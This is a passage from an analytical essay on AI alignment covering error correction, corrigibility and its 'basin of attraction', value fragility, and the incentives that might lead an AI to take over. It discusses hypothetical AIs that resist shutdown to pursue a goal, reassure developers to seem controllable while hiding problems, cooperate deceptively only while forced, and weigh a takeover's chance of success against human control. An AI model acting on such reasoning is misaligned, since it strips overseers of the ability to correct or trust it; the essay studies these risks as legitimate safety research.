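Quantilizing and early stopping aim to make an imperfect objective safe to use. People may also be able to improve the objective after an AI starts acting on it. Grace pointed out that the outcome then depends on whether people can correct errors faster than AI systems gain influence.

Suppose AI systems push the world 2 points off course each year, and people then undo half of the accumulated deviation. The deviation left after each correction levels off at 2 points. But if the push doubles every year while people still undo only half, the deviation eventually doubles every year too. A correction process that works well at first can therefore fail later, even if it still removes the same share of the deviation.

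Similarly, in the earlier example of an expanding range of options, if the agent's reach doubles every year, people have to halve the proxy's error about every year to keep the agent's choices safe. In the discussion of Grace's 2019 essay, Shah thought that freezing an AI's learned values and then increasing its capabilities was reasonably likely to go badly, but he expected an AI to continue learning.

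Grace notes that the world already contains many powerful agents, including corporations and some individuals, whose aims differ from most people's. Laws and social pressure restrain them, and people adjust these restraints over time. She finds the present situation fairly alarming, but it isn't obvious to her that imperfectly aligned AI would make it worse, and such AI might even help correct it.

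One participant replied that these restraints work because no single agent has much more power than the rest. An AI more powerful than most other actors combined could resist them, even if it gained that power slowly through steps that each seemed worthwhile. Another participant worried that people might make some improvements and then lose the chance to correct the remaining errors. Correction also has to come before any irreversible damage, so a good average rate of correction is not enough.

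### Respect for human control

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, suggested that if an AI understood and respected people's desire for autonomy and control, it would presumably ask permission before doing anything drastic and irreversible. People could still correct its other values later, even if it had gained power quickly.

Researchers call an AI *corrigible* if it cooperates with people who want to correct it or shut it down. Corrigibility changes which errors matter most. An AI that undervalued discovery but respected human control would let people object to its plans and change its objective, whereas one that had almost perfect values but resisted correction would keep whatever error remained.

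Paul Christiano, also an alignment researcher, makes the stronger claim that a sufficiently corrigible AI will tend to become more corrigible. He imagines an AI that acts on people's short-term preferences, which include being able to correct it. If the AI notices that people can't fully correct it, it has a reason to help them fix the problem. Christiano concludes that developers do not have to hit a narrow target, because there is a broad *basin of attraction*, a range of starting points from which the AI moves towards acceptable behaviour.

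Suppose an AI's distance from full corrigibility is e, and each round of correction changes it to 2e². Starting at 0.4, the distance falls to 0.32, then 0.20 and then 0.08. Starting at 0.6, it rises to 0.72 and then to 1.04. The edge of the basin is at 0.5, and any initial error below that shrinks toward zero, even if it is quite large. The ordinary continuity argument requires the initial error to be small enough for the final loss to be acceptable, whereas Christiano's claim requires only that the AI start inside the basin and avoid irreversible harm while it is being corrected.

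Max Harms agrees that there may be such a basin but doesn't expect corrigibility to emerge from training an AI to satisfy people's immediate preferences. He proposes making corrigibility the AI's only goal, because an AI that also wanted to cure cancer, for example, would have a reason to resist being shut down before it found a cure. Harms argues that corrigibility, unlike most useful goals, doesn't lead an agent to protect that goal from change, so an AI that had almost acquired it would probably help people instill it fully.

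*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* argues that, in the original idea of corrigibility, nothing pulls an AI towards greater corrigibility. Improvement comes from engineers, who can repeatedly work on the AI's other properties because it permits changes. If they misunderstand a fault, the AI's cooperation alone won't correct it. Christiano and Harms both want to preserve this opportunity for repeated improvement, but differ on how to build an AI that allows it.

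Corrigibility is also hard to measure because it depends partly on motives, which are hard to observe. Developers therefore have no perfect test that they could train an AI to pass and repeat after every change. An AI that wants people to *feel* in control may behave almost exactly like one that wants them to *be* in control. The first AI might reassure uneasy developers instead of revealing the problem, and further training on their approval could strengthen this habit. Even if true corrigibility has a basin of attraction, this imitation might have one nearby.

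Critics also question whether an AI's motives would stay stable as it learned more. Its concept of "human control" might change once it understood how easily it could influence what people want. A deceptive AI would be outside the basin from the start, because it would cooperate with correction only while it had to.

There is little direct evidence on these questions. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Harms about his proposal, says Harms observed that essentially no empirical work had followed it, including benchmarks or training runs. Harms has called for collaborators to run such tests. A useful test would train several models to different degrees of corrigibility, let each help design its next round of training, and measure whether the less corrigible models became more corrigible or less.

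## What counts as a small loss

A valid bound on the loss does not settle whether the loss is acceptable, and whether it counts as small depends on the benchmark. If the best reachable future is vast enough, an AI that achieved 90 percent of that future's value would fall short by more value than people have enjoyed in all of history, yet perhaps nobody living in the resulting world would have any complaint.

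### Four benchmarks

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, uses a scale on which near-term extinction is worth 0 and a "best feasible future" is worth 1. A best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go for humanity. A future is near-best if it is worth at least 0.9 and mostly great if it is worth at least 0.5. These values are defined by gambles, so a future worth 0.5 is as good as a 50% chance of a best feasible future and a 50% chance of extinction.

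Suppose an AI with slightly wrong values would produce a future worth 0.08. The values of the benchmarks in this table are invented.

| Benchmark | Value | The AI's future, by comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 0.92 worse |
| Future that other people's values would produce | 0.1 | 0.02 worse |
| Present world, continued | 0.0001 | 0.0799 better |
| Extinction | 0 | 0.08 better |

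The optimist uses the first benchmark in claiming that the future would be nearly the best. Grace uses the second, and Yudkowsky's phrase "almost nothing of worth" suggests the last. An estimate by MacAskill makes the second row more plausible. In a companion essay from Forethought, he puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at only 5 to 10 percent of what it could be.

### Human values as a region

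Grace argues that an AI whose values fall within the range of human values is, in expectation, no worse than another human ruler. She adds that the same person might reach different values after long reflection, depending on chance events along the way. A slightly misaligned AI could therefore have values that its own developer might have reached. The range of human values sits inside a larger range, which includes values that incentives can restrain. People with terrible aims usually behave tolerably because it is in their interest, although Grace expects incentives to restrain a more capable agent less well.

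The phrase "in expectation" matters because the region also contains Stalin, and an AI could be much worse than a typical person if errors in training tend to push it towards the edge of the region. Rule by one other person is also a low standard for anyone who expects power to remain divided.

Grace acknowledges that losing one's influence to someone else could be a huge loss if other people's futures are worth far less by one's own values and one had expected to control some small part of the future. Suppose a woman expects her values to guide 1 percent of the future, and she assigns a value of 1 to a future guided entirely by them. If she considers other people's futures half as good as her own, she expects a value of 0.505, and losing her share reduces this only to 0.5. If she considers them a ten-thousandth as good, losing her share removes 99 percent of the value she expected. Grace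 doubts that both conditions hold, and says that if they do, people should worry about more general problems than AI.

### Human values under strong optimization

Carlsmith asks whether people's values are close enough to each other to survive strong optimization. Extremal Goodhart, the tendency of a correlation to break down in extreme cases, applies to any two sets of values that differ, including those of two people. Some of Carlsmith's friends would accept futures that Yudkowsky treats as ruined, such as repeating an optimal experience forever or living in a machine that simulates a good life.

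He also compares classical utilitarians, who want to maximize happiness minus suffering, with negative utilitarians, who want only to reduce suffering. The two groups think alike and often share the same communities, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss while negative utilitarians would empty it. Classical utilitarians might even disagree among themselves about which kind of pleasure to produce. Egoists such as Bob and Sally disagree more simply, since each wants good things for themselves.

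AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* (2024) gives the example of a utilitarian and a Christian who both work to reduce poverty. With far more power, the utilitarian might replace humanity with efficient pleasure-producing systems, while the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God. Each might consider the other's future a radical loss. Carlsmith quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who compares this pattern to the San Francisco Bay Area's train lines, which share a route through the city and then diverge to opposite ends of the region.

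These examples show that people's ideal futures differ, but not how much each person would value someone else's. One person may also lose much more than the other from getting the other's ideal future. An empty universe is worthless to a classical utilitarian, but a strict negative utilitarian has no objection to a universe of pure bliss, because it contains no suffering. Carlsmith thinks that a great many people would produce futures far better than one full of paperclips, the standard example of a worthless outcome.

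If he is wrong about that, and small differences between people's values would ruin the future by one another's standards, then fragility would apply to any person or group with enough power, not only to AI. AI could still make the problem worse by giving particular people that power, which is the risk AI Impacts describes. If he is right, at least some differences in values do not ruin the future even under strong optimization, and a pessimist has to explain why an AI's differences would be more harmful. One possible explanation is that an AI might lack a value that nearly all people share, such as concern for conscious experience.

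Another possibility is that people's values might converge after enough reflection. Carlsmith therefore separates the question of how much people's values would still differ after reflection from the question of how much value is lost when a remaining difference is subject to strong optimization. He guesses that slightly different versions of one person would often end up with the same values. If everyone ended up with the same values, their contentment with one another's futures would not be evidence of how much value a small difference loses.

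Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that reflection would lead people to agree. In their companion essay for Forethought, they argue that people now agree on the importance of health and wealth largely because these serve many different aims. Once everyone has them, people will have to decide what to use them for, and their choices could differ far more than they do now.

A reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that if adding agents with different values always made a person worse off, population growth would too, since it reduces everyone's share of power. The reader doubted that life would be better on an Earth with 800 million people than on one with 8 billion. This is a good reply to the claim that sharing the world with different agents is always harmful, but it applies less to an agent that controls everything, because newcomers today have to trade with others and obey laws. The reader also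 allowed that AIs might be warlike or form a coalition against humans.

### Value fragility and takeover

Carlsmith distinguishes two questions, what an AI would do with the world after a takeover and whether it would attempt one. Value fragility bears directly on the first question, but much less on the second if takeover is easy. Suppose human control would give an AI 99 percent of the value it could get by taking over. If the AI were sure to succeed and objected to nothing it would have to do, it would still have a reason to take over for the last 1 percent. Even an AI with excellent values might have such a reason, unless it objected to takeover itself, for example because it valued legitimate government.

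Fragility matters more when takeover is difficult, because the AI must weigh the risk of failure against how bad it thinks human control would be. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 1 to the AI, a failed one is worth 0, and continued human control is worth h. On average, the AI gains by trying only if its chance of success is above h. If it values a human-run future at 0.99, it needs more than a 99 percent chance of success, but if it values that future at 0.01, a 2 percent chance is enough.

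The proof of the 2ε bound also works with U and V exchanged. If an AI's objective V is within ε of people's true utility U everywhere, and people bring about the reachable future with the highest U, that future's V is within 2ε of the highest reachable. A nearly aligned AI would then have little to gain from taking over. But if people achieve only 10 percent of the best future's value, an AI with almost the same values could gain a great deal by replacing them.

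Carlsmith lists several ways an AI could be content with human control even if value is fragile. It might get nearly all the value it wants from a small amount of resources, care mostly about the near future, or follow rules that forbid seizing power. People could also credibly commit to sharing power with AI systems, so that a human-run future would be reasonably good by the AI's standards.

He is less sure that dividing power among many agents would protect people if none of those agents shares their exact values. If one AI fills its part of the universe with paperclips and another uses staples, the variety adds little. But an agent that cares even slightly about what others want can make a large difference to people with modest wants. One reader pointed out that a selfish man survives among billions of far more powerful people with different values because laws and moral norms leave him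 some freedom and property.

### The size of the target

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best. They begin with a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people live happily and freely, science advances, nature recovers and war has ended. They then look for serious flaws that its inhabitants might not notice.

It might be far too small, since a civilization spread across a galaxy could contain billions of times as many good lives. It might also mistreat digital minds, by letting people own them or shutting them down when they finish a task. Giving every such mind a vote could also be a mistake, if human values matter and digital minds soon outnumber people. Even the nature of a good life is uncertain. Machines that experience constant bliss might be the best possible use of resources or an almost complete waste, depending on whether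 anything besides experience matters. On many of these questions, every option is a disaster according to some reasonable moral view.

Whether these flaws lose most of the available value depends on how one judges certain gambles. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary of their essay, compares a guaranteed common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 10 percent chance of a truly best-case future and a 90 percent chance of extinction. Their intuitions strongly favour the guarantee, which would make the common-sense utopia worth more than 0.1 on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best-case future is 1. They conclude that this intuition is mistaken, though they say taking such a gamble could still be wrong. An optimist can keep the intuition and reject their estimate of the loss.

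Their conclusion also doesn't contradict the continuity argument. They measure how often a future would be mostly great if nobody made a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best one. An AI that maximized a close approximation of U would be making such an effort, and the 2ε bound would apply however rare good futures were. A narrow target is a problem only for an AI whose error is large compared with the differences in value between futures.

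### Ten factors at 90 percent

An objective can be slightly wrong in many respects but very wrong overall. Suppose again that the value of the future is a product, this time of ten factors, each measured as a share of its best possible level. If an AI achieves 90 percent of every factor, the result is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent of the best, whereas a sum with equal weights would give 90 percent.

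| Level of every factor | Value with 5 factors | Value with 10 factors | Value with 100 factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 90% |

The product is continuous, and its value approaches 100 percent as the shortfalls shrink to zero. But with ten factors, each must reach about 93 percent for the future to be mostly great and about 99 percent for it to be near-best. The example is also consistent with the 2ε bound. If an AI loses 65 percent of the best value, its objective must be wrong about some outcome by at least 32.5 percent of that value, even if it looks only 10 percent wrong about each factor.

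The model's result depends on all the factors falling short together. The earlier budget with slightly wrong weights lost only half a percent, because money taken from joy went to satisfaction and discovery. Ten factors can all fall by 10 percent if the AI slightly misunderstands each one and spends resources on an inferior version, such as a kind of happiness 90 percent as good as the real thing. So misjudging the relative importance of several goods may be much less harmful than misunderstanding all of them.

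Moorhouse and MacAskill use a harsher version in which each factor is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. With five independent factors, the expected value of the future is about 0.03, and a future better than three quarters of the others is worth about 0.034. The result depends heavily on independence. If all five factors always had the same value, the expected value would be one sixth, or about 0.17, even though each factor would still average one half.

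Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented on the summary, pointed out that if value is this fragile, fixing one problem achieves little. With ten factors each at 90 percent, perfecting one raises the total only from 35 to 39 percent. He concluded that efforts to improve the future matter most in worlds where value is less fragile and civilization tends to get things right. MacAskill replied that this is probably true with a hundred factors but might not be with five. He added that some efforts could improve every factor at once or fix the last one that is wrong.

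### Linear and bounded views of value

Moral views also differ over whether a larger future can make up for a less efficient one. On a *linear* view, doubling the resources that people use well doubles the value. On a *bounded* view, value has an upper limit, so further resources eventually add almost nothing.

Suppose the best future uses 100 units of resources well, while an AI with slightly wrong values uses 50 units well and wastes the rest.

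| View | Value of x units used well | Share of value lost |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | x | 50% |
| Limit on the difference humanity makes | x/(1 + x) | 1% |
| Limit on the whole universe, which has a million good units elsewhere | Increase in y/(1 + y) when y rises from 1,000,000 to 1,000,000 + x | 50% |

The last view is bounded but behaves almost exactly like the linear one, because everything humanity can do is a tiny addition to a very large total. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the universe is probably large enough for this to be true.

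On linear views, a loss is small only if a civilization uses nearly all the resources within reach and puts them to nearly the best use. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal civilization confined to the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill also suspect that the best uses of resources are far better than almost all the others. They cite a survey in which more than half the respondents said that their most intense experience had been at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence about what future minds could experience, but if the suspicion is right, a slightly wrong idea of happiness could lose most of the possible value.

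Whether a limit on the difference humanity makes favours the optimist depends on how suffering is counted. One version adds up good and bad things separately and applies the same limit to each total. Suppose that a common-sense utopia around one star gets at least halfway to the limit for good things. A civilization around 10²² stars might then get almost all the way. But if one star's worth of its resources produced equally intense bad things, those would get at least halfway to their own limit, and overall value would fall below half the maximum. On this view, an AI could lose most of the available value through an error far too rare for any test to find.

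The other version subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit, so one bad star hardly matters. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that this view makes a mostly great future fairly easy to reach. But they object that if the good and bad things in millions of galaxies cancelled out exactly, adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one.

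A commenter on the summary proposed multiplying people's average welfare by a function of population that levels off. One more star system of happy people would then add little value to a future that already contained millions of galaxies. MacAskill agreed that this avoids the problem and traced the basic idea to the economist Yew-Kwang Ng. But he said the view must still count only the difference humanity makes, or it becomes linear in practice. He also thought it would probably make early extinction look desirable, because a small chance of a terrible future could outweigh a large chance of a good one.

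Linear views have unattractive implications too. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that, on such views, a 0.001 percent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Someone who finds that harder to accept than the problems with bounded views can reasonably keep a bounded one. Averaging the views doesn't settle the matter, because the result depends on how one converts the utilities from each view to a common scale.

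Even on a linear view, a large loss compared with the best future can be an enormous gain compared with the present. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warns that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best may sound barren, even though its joy, freedom and discoveries could far exceed anything people have enjoyed so far. One reader asked why people should aim at a narrow target they will probably miss, instead of steadily improving the world they have. Moorhouse answered that aiming for great futures is a rule of thumb, and that he hopes both approaches recommend similar actions, such as preventing extreme concentrations of power. The reader cited the philosopher Gerald Gaus, who discusses cases where the nearest improvement moves away from the ideal. In such a case, people who compare futures with the present might want a different AI from people who compare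 them with the best possible one.
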